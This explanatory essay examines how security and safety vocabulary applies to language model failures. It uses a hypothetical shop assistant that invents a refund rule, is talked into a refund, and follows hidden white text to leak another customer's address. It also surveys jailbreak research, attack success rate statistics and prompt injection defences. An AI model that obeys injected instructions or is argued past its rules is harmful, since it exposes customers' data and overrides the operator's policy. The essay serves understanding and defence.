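# How security and safety words change meaning when applied to language model failures

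## What do safety, security and related words mean in their home fields?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what should come next, based on patterns in a very large stock of examples. Chatbots, coding tools and customer-service assistants run on such models, and they fail in ways that older software mostly did not. They produce fluent falsehoods, and users can get them to break their rules through what they type. The people who describe these failures took most of their words from other fields. *Attack*, *exploit* and *vulnerability* come from computer security, *hazard* from safety engineering, *red teaming* from military exercises and *hallucination* from medicine. Practitioners in those fields had more or less settled what each word meant and had built habits around it, such as whom to blame, whom to call and what to count as a repair.

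An invented shop will illustrate these words. It runs a customer-service assistant on a language model. The assistant reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends replies.

In case A, a customer asks the assistant whether she can return opened headphones. Nobody has tricked the assistant, but it tells her she has sixty days, when the shop allows only fourteen. She waits a month, the shop refuses the return, and she loses £80.

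In case B, a customer who has missed the fourteen-day deadline argues with the assistant for half an hour and tells it that a manager has already approved his refund. The assistant wrongly promises him the money.

In case C, someone sends the shop a message that includes an instruction to the assistant in white text on a white background. The instruction is to look up a different customer's order and email her name and address to an outside account, and the assistant follows it.

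The way the model produces text explains all three cases. The model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible fragment of a word is to come next. Software picks one of the likely fragments, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get "fourteen days" on Monday and "sixty" on Tuesday. The sixty-day rule in case A is a likely continuation because plenty of return policies read like that, and nothing compares the sentence with this shop's policy unless the shop has built a check. Cases B and C depend on the model receiving the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the order records in one stream. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the shop's instructions priority, but the training produces only a tendency, and no part of the model enforces that priority the way an operating system enforces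 a file permission.

### Safety and security

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants tell safety from security by which way the harm runs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write as specialists in software on which lives depend. For them safety concerns the harm that a system may do to its environment, and security the harm that the environment may do to the system. An autopilot that pushes the nose down without a command is a safety problem. A stranger inside the autopilot's software is a security problem. (English at least has two words. Electropedia (2013), an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, notes that many other languages have one.)

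Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, repeats this rule but rightly adds that it is not a complete definition, because security problems can cause safety problems and safety measures can create security problems. An intrusion into a railway's network is a security problem, and it becomes a safety problem as well if it makes the brakes fail. Safety equipment can also give intruders a way in, as when engineers add a remote diagnostic port or an emergency maintenance password.

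Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead distinguish the two by intent, with safety dealing with accidents and security with people who mean harm. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message *m* that noise on the line may corrupt. She attaches a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), which is a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes the number from what he received, and a mismatch tells him that the message has changed. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and can compute a new checksum for her version. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that Eve does not have. The message is changed in both cases, but the remedies differ because Eve, unlike noise, can adapt.

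The two rules, direction of harm and intent, usually agree, but they can conflict. Line noise is damage to a system from the outside world, so it counts as security by direction, but Lin and colleagues classify it as safety. When a fraudster uses a correctly working chatbot to write scam letters, the harm runs outward from the system, so the case is safety by direction and security by intent. Security's own reference books don't settle which rule to use either. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), intended for people who write internet standards, defines security broadly enough to include accidental loss.

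A workable compromise distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm and limits security to cases with an adversary. Safety means keeping a system from harming people, property or the environment, whatever the cause. Security means protecting a system and its data from an adversary, a person or group that deliberately tries to make the system fail or to misuse it. Under these definitions, line noise is a safety matter only if it leads to such harm.

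Safety in this sense belongs to a whole system in a particular setting. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. By that standard, "is this model safe?" is incomplete because it leaves out the system and the setting. The sentence about sixty days costs a customer money in a shop but harms nobody in a short story. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that attention is moving from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they think is the wrong direction.

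### The vocabulary of security

Security specialists usually divide what an adversary can damage into three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, integrity means that nobody changes it without permission, and availability means that permitted users can use the system when they need it. Case C is a clear loss of confidentiality. Case B is harder to classify because no data leaked, nobody altered a record, and the assistant kept running. Stretching integrity to cover the assistant's promises would make it cover nearly any wrong output, including the one in case A.

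A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can use to break a stated security policy. An exploit is the method or code that makes use of it. Without a stated rule about what the system must prevent, nobody can tell a weakness from a feature. Official usage is looser. NIST's *vulnerability* page, part of the US standards agency's online glossary, lists eighteen entries for the word. Some require a violation of the system's security policy. Others include weaknesses that an accident could "trigger", and the shortest entry reads "The inability to withstand adversity." The assistant in case A has a vulnerability under that last definition, but so do many ordinary objects. The glossary's plainer term, *weakness*, includes any defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behaviour, which describes case A without implying an intruder.

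The exploit in case C is the white line of text. In case B it is a conversation, which may work once and fail the next time because the model's output varies. Some exploits for ordinary software are also unreliable. An exploit for a race condition, where the result depends on which of two processes reaches a shared piece of memory first, can take several tries.

*Threat* is used less consistently than the other words. Shirey defines it as a potential for violation of security, which can be intentional, like a burglar, or accidental, like a flood, and remarks that people frequently misuse the word to mean a vulnerability. A threat model is a narrower description of who the adversary is, what they want and what they can do. In case C, the adversary is anyone who can send the shop a message. They want other customers' details, and they can write text but have no direct access to the shop's computers.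 In case B, the adversary is a customer who wants money and can write text.

Case A has no adversary to include in a threat model. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues more generally that threat modelling protects a system from outsiders, so it is the wrong tool for finding harm that the system itself may do. Khlaaf still includes it in a wider safety assessment, because an adversary can be one cause of harm.

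### The vocabulary of safety engineering

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The US defence department's standard, quoted in the *System Safety* article of SEBoK, an online handbook of systems engineering, defines it as "a real or potential condition" that could end in death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. In case A, the hazard is that the assistant can state refund terms the shop does not offer. That condition exists before any customer loses money, so engineers can look for it without waiting for an accident, which is why the term is useful to them.

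Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose one refund conversation in 500 contains an invented rule, and one in ten of those costs a customer £80. The expected loss is 1.6 pence per conversation, or £16,000 over a million conversations. Khlaaf gives a similar illustration for a model whose text encodes bias against some groups, rating the severity "critical" and the likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. The inputs to these calculations are hard to estimate. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so nobody can work out the one-in-500 rate from a specification.

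Definitions of harm also vary. The first edition of Guide 51, a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on how standards should deal with safety, limits harm to physical injury and damage to health or property. This excludes the leaked address in case C. Khlaaf's definition adds damage to the natural environment and monetary assets, so it covers the customer in case A better than the one in case C.

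A failure is a system's inability to perform a required function, or to perform it within specified limits. Khlaaf, following an international vocabulary for software engineering, separates failures from faults, the defects in the software that can cause them. If the shop wrote its limits down, all three cases are failures. The fault is harder to find in a language model than in conventional software, where an engineer can look for the wrong line of code, because no line in the model contains the sixty-day rule. Hardware parts break at random, at rates that engineers can measure, while software fails systematically, from a cause that stays until someone changes the design. A language model that answers the same question correctly 499 times out of 500 doesn't fit either description well, so the usual statistics do not help much.

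Harm can also come from a system that does exactly what its specification requires. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its implementation departed from the safety requirements. They trace the accidents to requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. Their example is the fatal 737 crashes, where the requirements did not address the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

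Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend or value. Khlaaf objects to treating it as a kind of safety. To an engineer, a statement of what people want from a system is a requirement, while safety concerns the harm that might follow even when the system meets that requirement. Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car get into the right lane for its turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another driver, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared.

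The objection is strong against alignment with a developer's wishes. A shop could align its assistant perfectly with a wish to pay fewer refunds, and its customers would be worse off. The objection is weaker against people who mean alignment with human values in general, since they can answer that not harming other drivers is one of those values. Khlaaf replies that well-meant specifications produce hazards nobody foresaw, so somebody has to look for them anyway. That seems right, but it supports doing hazard analysis as well as alignment, which alignment researchers could accept.

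| Word | A: invented refund rule | B: refund by persuasion | C: hidden text leaks data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fits, if lost money counts as harm | Poor fit: only the shop loses | Fits, if lost privacy counts as harm |
| Security | Poor fit: no adversary | Fits, if the customer means to cheat | Fits |
| Vulnerability | Only on the loosest definitions | Fits, if the refund rule is a security policy | Fits |
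| Hazard | Fits | Fits, for the shop's own money | Fits |
| Failure | Fits, with no fault to point at | Same | Same |
| Alignment | Fits: the shop never wanted this | Fits | Fits, but leaves out the adversary |

Case B has the most conditions attached, and the shop cannot check one of them. The customer who cites a manager's approval may be lying or may honestly misremember a phone call, and the transcript is identical either way. If security requires an adversary, the right word for the event depends on whether the customer meant to deceive, and the shop has to decide how to fix its assistant without knowing that.

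### How words drift

Meaning drift is a change in what a word covers or implies as a new group takes it up. It is common and not in itself an error. Zhao mentions that *sandbox* came from children's play and that *firewall* was once a builder's term. The older meaning of *firewall* doesn't confuse people who work with servers. Security's own vocabulary was never stable either. In many glossary entries, Shirey warns writers against using a word in particular senses, and the entry for *token* calls it "heavily overloaded" before listing several meanings.

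Sometimes a word's meaning broadens. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that AI researchers use *safety* as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms. Lin and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which counts keeping people from using AI for "nefarious purposes" as part of safety. All three of the shop's failures are safety failures in this wide sense. The broad meaning gives a large common effort a single name, but engineers can no longer tell from that name whether to look for an adversary.

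A word can also keep associations that no longer hold. Khlaaf worries that safety and security terms give false assurance by suggesting a rigour that nobody has applied. Somebody who knows aviation expects a "safety framework" to include hazard analysis, plus independent components that catch the errors of any part engineers cannot vouch for. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such protective architecture in the corporate and national AI frameworks they had examined by late 2024. Long before chatbots, ISO/IEC addressed a similar problem by recommending "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because readers are likely to take *safety* as a guarantee against harm.

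Two groups can also use the same word in different senses, each correct in its own field. Bloomfield and Rushby list *hazard*, *confidence*, *risk* and *model* among the words that mean different things in different communities. Statutes add their own definitions, and several authors have proposed a shared vocabulary. Shirey defines *risk* as the expected loss, given the probability that a threat will exploit a vulnerability and do damage. For a safety engineer, *risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm from a hazard, whether or not there is a threat. A security analyst who takes "threat" to mean an adversary can therefore record no risk in case A, while a safety engineer records a risk of 1.6 pence per conversation.

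## How did "attack" come to describe a typed prompt?

Many researchers would call the half-hour of argument in case B an attack on the shop's assistant. They would use the same word if a student typed those sentences at home to see what the model does, or if a program generated them for a test. In security, an attack is a deliberate attempt by an adversary to break a system's protections. Machine learning researchers adopted the word in the mid-2000s, when they were working on filters that real adversaries wanted to get past, and kept using it as fewer of their experiments involved such adversaries.

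### Spammers and intruders

In the early 2000s, many spam filters learned from labelled examples which words tend to appear in junk mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) observed that nearly all such methods assume the data will not change in response to them. Spammers responded to the filters by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Engineers then adjusted the filters, and the spammers found new tricks.

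Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. The spammer changes a message *x* into a disguised version *x′* only if the cost of the changes, W(*x*, *x′*), is less than ΔU, the gain from getting past the filter. If a delivered message is worth 10 units more to him than a blocked one, he will use a disguise that costs 6 units but not one that costs 12. Part of the cost is lost business, because an advert disguised too heavily no longer sells anything.

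Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic that this spammer knows everything about the filter. Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and learns about the filter by sending test messages. They called the results "adversarial attacks". For filters that add up a weight for each word, they proved that if every word is equally hard to change, the spammer needs only a manageable number of test messages to find a disguise that changes at most twice as many words as necessary.

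The main example in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) was an intrusion detector, a program that learns to recognise break-ins from network traffic. The paper used *attack* only for attempts against the learning program and *intrusion* for attempts against the computers it protects, while noting that many researchers used *attack* for both. Someone who feeds the detector misleading traffic until it ignores a certain kind of break-in is attacking the detector in order to intrude on the network. Another attacker might cause so many false alarms that the administrators switch the detector off. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) used more of the security vocabulary in *The security of machine learning*, where they described the ability of these systems to adapt as a "vulnerability" that attackers can "exploit".

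The opponents in this work fooled classifiers to get something else, such as a sale or access to a network. They were already altering images, too. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recount how spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005, where word filters could not detect it. Filter makers responded with software that reads text from images, and the spammers then added random noise to the images.

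### Small changes to pictures

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a neural network classified correctly and changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The network gave the altered photographs different labels. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) says this line of research began with a surprising fact about neural networks and had no security motivation. Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers nonetheless treat the 2013 work as the start of research on attacking machine learning. They date that research to the spam work of 2004.

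In the usual experiment, a researcher with full access to a network looks for a small change to a picture that maximises the network's error in labelling it. The size of the change is limited. For example, no pixel's brightness may move by more than four steps on a scale from 0 to 255. To decide which way to move each pixel, the researcher uses the network's gradients, which measure how fast the error rises as each pixel changes. Researchers came to call this search an attack, the altered picture an adversarial example, and a method for resisting the attack a defence.

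*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes how this became a "standard" threat model, in which a network counts as robust if it still labels a certain percentage of altered test pictures correctly. The adversary in this model is much simpler than the one in the spam game. He only wants a wrong label, and instead of costs he faces a limit, ε, on the distance between the original picture and the altered one.

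### Does anyone attack this way?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would want to attack using only invisible changes to its input, and found no compelling example. The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. But an attacker could knock the sign over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally does need to fool a copyright detector, but the changes don't have to be invisible because viewers will put up with a cropped picture.

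They concluded that papers on defences had mostly studied "toy games", and they backed this up with an experiment. They took the best defended network of the time for reading handwritten digits, which nobody had yet beaten with alterations within the size limit it was built to withstand. They altered only the background, leaving the digits legible, and the network got every picture wrong. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries. They pointed out that an adversary can even submit unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. Many defences raise the error rate on unaltered pictures, which makes this simplest attack easier.

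In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) concluded that criminals use simple tactics. They found no case caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. They also examined data from a security company whose phishing website detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

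This is decent evidence that simple methods still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. A page that fooled the detector completely would not be among the ones it was unsure about, and an altered input may not show how its maker computed it. The researchers' slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Nobody seems to have settled the question since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detectors, still relies on their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

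Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking machine learning from the top four security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only three gave any cost in dollars. Researchers usually counted queries to the model instead, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while a team that used 608 was the first. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote papers that use "white-box", a term for an attacker with inside knowledge, inconsistently. In some papers the attacker has the training data, and in others he does not.

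An attack can be a useful test even if no attacker exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for testing a model this way, and only one involves a real adversary. Another is to find out how a system behaves in the worst case. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, but a deliberate search might find it. The third is to measure how far machine perception still is from human perception. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) also treats the adversary as a convenient stand-in for the worst case.

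Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes are "highly limited" as a model of real threats. They answer that a network which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. They also openly stretch the vocabulary, explaining in a footnote that they say "defense" for simplicity even where the motive has nothing to do with security. (The disagreement is not really between two camps, since Ian Goodfellow signed both this paper and the one by Gilmer and colleagues.)

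Thinking like attackers has also helped researchers be honest about how well defences work. By 2018, researchers trying to break published defences had shown that 18 were weaker than reported. Authors who run only the standard tests on their own defence are likely to miss such weaknesses, so Carlini and colleagues want a new attack designed for each defence.

Worst-case testing is useful, and it is a sensible way to look for hazards in a car's vision system, but its results show less than the name suggests. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a failed search does not show that no bad input exists, because the search may have missed it. The usual score is also an average over many pictures, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that "90% robust accuracy" gives no information about the pictures that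 are easiest to attack.

Gilmer and colleagues attribute the flood of papers to rules that were easy to quantify, which made follow-up research easy. The word *attack* therefore doesn't explain all of it, since researchers would probably have liked a clear numerical target under any name. But the security vocabulary made it easier to present the results as protection against criminals.

### People who type

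Researchers applied the same kind of search to text, using a program to find a string of characters that makes a language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse are called jailbreaks, and people can also write them without a program. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began posting jailbreaks written in ordinary English within hours.

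Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 of these people in December 2022 and January 2023. They approached the most active posters and asked each one to suggest others. The participants included research scientists, an artist, a startup founder and an inventory worker at a weed farm. The interviewers used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis. They tagged more than 2,000 passages and identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques for attacking a model.

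The researchers use the word *attack*, but it was not among the seven most common answers when they asked participants what they called the activity, although some participants used it elsewhere in their interviews. Six said "prompt engineering", four "red teaming" and four "prompt injection". Others said "hacking" or "gaming", and one said "spellcasting". Participants often used military imagery, and their most common metaphor described the model as a fortress, with walls, guards and backdoors.

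Most participants did it for fun. Many were curious, and some worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the weaknesses. One wanted people to understand that OpenAI did not have its models under control. Others did it for a living, or hoped to, and several enjoyed the attention online. None reported wanting to do harm.

That last finding is limited because people rarely confess to crimes in an interview, as Inie and colleagues acknowledge, and they had recruited people who share their methods openly. The study is good evidence that many people attack language models without malice, but it can't be used to estimate what share of jailbreak prompts comes from fraudsters. The hobbyists are still adversaries in the strict sense, because they deliberately try to make a system fail, but a reader who sees "attackers" in a headline will probably imagine thieves.

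Participants also cared about who saw the output. One argued that it hardly matters if someone gets a private chatbot to say something rude and nobody else sees it. The same person described an outsider who had tricked a website that wrote illustrated children's stories into showing beheadings. The word *attack* also covers cases that take the same effort but do very different harm. Inie and colleagues point out that a user who goads a model for twenty turns until it produces a slur is unlikely to be shocked by it, while a model that leaks private data after twenty turns is still dangerous.

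### Attack success rate

Researchers who test hundreds of prompts usually report an attack success rate, which sounds like the share of attacks that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the term misleading in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. It normally measures the share of *goals* that the attacker reaches, such as getting instructions for a phishing website. Researchers may make many attempts at each goal and count it as reached if one succeeds.

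This matters a great deal. If one try works with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* tries works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 2% and *K* = 100, this comes to 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Two researchers could correctly report rates of 2% and 87% for the same prompt and model.

An average success rate over many goals also doesn't show how success varies between them. Suppose a test has 100 goals and the average success rate on a single try is 2%. If every goal has a 2% chance on each try, an attacker who tries each one 100 times will reach about 87 of them. But if two goals always work and the other 98 never do, the attacker will reach only two, no matter how many tries he makes.

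Chouldechova and colleagues found both effects in published work. One much-cited study compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, and reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. The study generated one response per goal with the established method and 392 with its own, eight from each of 49 model settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising of the 392. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

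They then repeated part of the experiment with equal numbers of tries. Making the model's choice of words more random left the single-try success rate at around 20%, except at the highest settings, but raised the rate for 49 tries. More of the goals had gone from almost no chance of success on each try to a small one, so repeated tries were more likely to achieve them.

Simply repeating a request turned out to be a strong competitor to jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and submitted each one unchanged to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, at a very random setting. They reached 83% of the goals, while the best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between the figures means little, but a jailbreak ought at least to work better than repeating the request.

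The choice of requests also matters. Those 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the "political activities" category, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were fine to answer. The original study had reported success above 80% in this category as a sign that the policy was failing.

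Somebody also has to decide what counts as success, and the judge is often another language model. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is then

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Suppose two models both produce harmful answers half the time. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers (*t*) and 30% of its safe ones (*f*), it reports a rate of 60%. If *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% for the second model, it reports 46%. The second model looks clearly safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

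### Do the jailbreaks matter?

Even a perfect judge of whether a model complied would not show that its output does any harm. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 workshop talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, made this complaint about the whole field. It accepted that worst-case searches have their place, but argued that they had taken over a disproportionate part of the literature, with little thought about whether the jailbreaks they find matter to real safety problems. Meanwhile, researchers had mostly ignored people who wear a model down over a long conversation, as the customer does in case B, although such people are very common.

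The speaker also attributed some high success rates to a change in the models. Developers have moved away from judgmental refusals, so a newer model may respond to a question with a careful, harmless answer where an older one would have lectured the user. A benchmark that counts every answer as a successful attack will then record a decline in safety. On privacy, the speaker thought it more urgent to ask whether a model passes on private data from material it has been given, as in Case C, than whether it recites its training data.

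Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) had made a related argument in a position paper a few months earlier. They wrote that a decade of robustness research had produced many defences that did well on the chosen metric but failed under better tests, and they warned that language model research risks repeating this, with worse consequences. They were worried about defences that nobody has tested hard enough, while the talk was about tests that may target the wrong thing. Both problems can exist at once, but stronger searches would help only with the first.

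A single successful jailbreak is still enough to show that a bad output is possible, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests with that purpose from their criticism. They object to comparing success rates, and recommend that researchers first write down a threat model, an approach that would have been largely familiar to the spam researchers of 2004. The threat model sets out what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have and under what conditions the attacker works.

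The right figure for the shop depends on the conditions. Suppose a hidden instruction like the one in case C works 2% of the time. If messages are free and nobody is watching, an attacker who sends 100 has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If the shop blocks each sender after three suspicious messages, and the attacker can't easily get a new address, his chance is about 6%.

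## Is prompt injection a kind of code injection?

In case C, hidden text in a message takes over the shop's assistant. Programmers call this trick prompt injection. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would abandon a translation if the text to be translated contained instructions to do something else. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed "prompt injection" as the obvious name because the trick reminded him of SQL injection, an old way of breaking into databases. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI that May as "command injection". The same article classes prompt injection as a type of code injection, which correctly describes the cause but is misleading about how to fix it.

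### The database version

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the shop's website looks up customers by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever a visitor types in the name box:

`select * from users where username = '[name]'`

This works for ordinary names. But only the quotation marks mark where the name starts and ends. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then add a command. In Willison's example, the command deletes the whole table of users.

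The best protection is a parameterised query. The programmer puts a placeholder where the name would go and sends the name to the database separately:

`select * from users where username = ?`

The name can no longer change the command. If a visitor types a command into the box, the program treats it as a name.

Willison hoped that language models would get something similar, with one slot for instructions and others for data, but said he had no idea whether anyone could build it. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had separate slots, and that instructions in the data slot could still override the intended ones. Four days after coining the term, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. In April 2023 he added a note to the original post saying that the separation looked "extremely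 difficult, if not impossible" with current models.

A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. In case C, the markers that separate the shop's instructions from the customer's message are in the same stream of text as both, and the model has only a trained tendency to treat them as boundaries.

A 2026 study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggests that this tendency depends heavily on writing style (reported in Willison 2026). They gave models user messages containing a passage written like a model's private reasoning. Some models treated the passage as their own reasoning and stopped following their rules. When the researchers reworded such passages in a different style but kept the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Both versions were marked as user text, so a model that relied on the markers would have treated them the same way.

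Even with better markers, the shop's assistant would still have to act on what a customer's message means, because "please cancel my order" should lead to a cancelled order. A database never has to do this with a customer's name. The shop wants some of the message to influence the assistant and some of it not to, and a placeholder can't separate the two.

### A deputy that anyone can confuse

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes without his surname, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two does harm. He thinks security staff who know SQL injection will expect a fix that removes the problem at its root. They may then buy a product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and give the assistant powers that are safe only if the product never fails. His evidence is that many of the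 web security specialists he talks to have misunderstood the problem in this way. This evidence is anecdotal, though he is in a good position to gather it.

He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that a user tricks into using permissions the user doesn't have. Suppose an office's printing program may write to the billing records, but the staff may not. An employee asks the program to save a copy of his document and gives the billing file as the destination, so the program overwrites the bills. The program used its own permission when it should have used the employee's, although nobody injected any code and it carried out the request as written. A programmer can fix this by making the program check whether the employee may write to that file.

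This is a better description of case C than SQL injection is, because it draws attention to what the assistant is allowed to do. The attacker cannot look up another customer's order, but the assistant can. (Willison had also discussed confused deputies, in April 2023.)

However, the same repair doesn't work for both, as David C acknowledges by adding "inherently". The printing program can identify the employee who made a request and check that person's permissions. The shop can't simply do the same, because its assistant produces a request to look up an order after reading text from the shop, the customer and perhaps a stranger, and nothing in the request reliably shows whose text caused it. David C concludes that organisations can lower the risk and limit the damage but not remove the weakness, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is too high.

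The word "deputy" may also encourage people to think of the model as an employee. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said the company wanted people to trust its web-browsing agent as they would a security-aware colleague. Willison objected that a computer, unlike a colleague, faces no consequences for abusing that trust.

### Should the name stay?

The name caught on quickly. Within four days, Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) had explained the problem to hobbyists by comparing it to SQL injection, and Ars Technica had covered a Twitter bot that pranksters had derailed. Programmers could also tell from the word "injection" that they should look at the point where their own text meets somebody else's. David C grants that confusion between data and instructions causes many serious weaknesses in ordinary software, and that prompt injection looks like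 another example.

He even uses the history of SQL injection as a warning. People first described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built many websites that used SQL and had no protection against it. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to everything. The comparison helps explain how prompt injection arises and how long an industry can ignore such a problem, but it misleads people who assume that the fix for SQL injection will also work for prompt injection. Willison himself warned against that assumption within days.

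The name "prompt injection" also hasn't kept people from giving the right advice. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. It still uses the name in its August 2026 list for language models, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP advises developers in that list to assume the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail. This is close to David C's position. Stating explicitly that no complete fix exists would probably help more than a new name.

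The word also misleadingly suggests that somebody is doing the injecting. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, describes a chatbot that started answering questions as a gerbil. Its builder had connected it to the manual for one of Willison's programs, and an example in the manual asked a model to play a witty gerbil. Willison called this an accidental prompt injection "attack", although there was no attacker. An OpenAI employee described a similar failure in a speech model, which would often say "Rome" when given a question about Italy's capital to read aloud. Both failures have the same cause as case C, but neither involved a suspicious sender who could be found.

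### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Many defences try to stop the deception itself by detecting hostile text, marking outside text more clearly or training the model to ignore instructions in it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. According to Willison, attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time, and human participants in a 500-person contest defeated all 12.

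Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying until one works. This standard is sensible for an assistant that holds customers' addresses, though harsh for a chatbot that only tells jokes.

Other designs assume that the deception will sometimes work. In 2023, Willison proposed one that uses two models. In the shop, the first model could look up orders and send emails but would never read a customer's message. The second would read messages but have no tools. The first could request a summary of message 1 and have ordinary software show it to an employee, without receiving the summary. The hidden text in case C would reach only the second model, which can't look anything up. It could still put a lie in the summary, and the employee might believe it. The first model also can't respond to anything a customer has written, which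 rules out much of what the shop wanted an assistant for. Willison called the design "a terrible solution" that might be the best available.

A simpler rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. While the shop's assistant reads a message, the order system would show it only the sender's orders. The white text might still deceive the assistant, but the attacker would get only his own address. In case B, ordinary software could refuse any refund after fourteen days. The assistant might still promise the money, leaving the shop with an angry customer and possibly a legal problem, but no payment would go out automatically.

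Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a rough test for designers. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- it reads untrusted text
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The assistant in case C has all three. Meta's diagram originally used the label "safe" for every combination of two. Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

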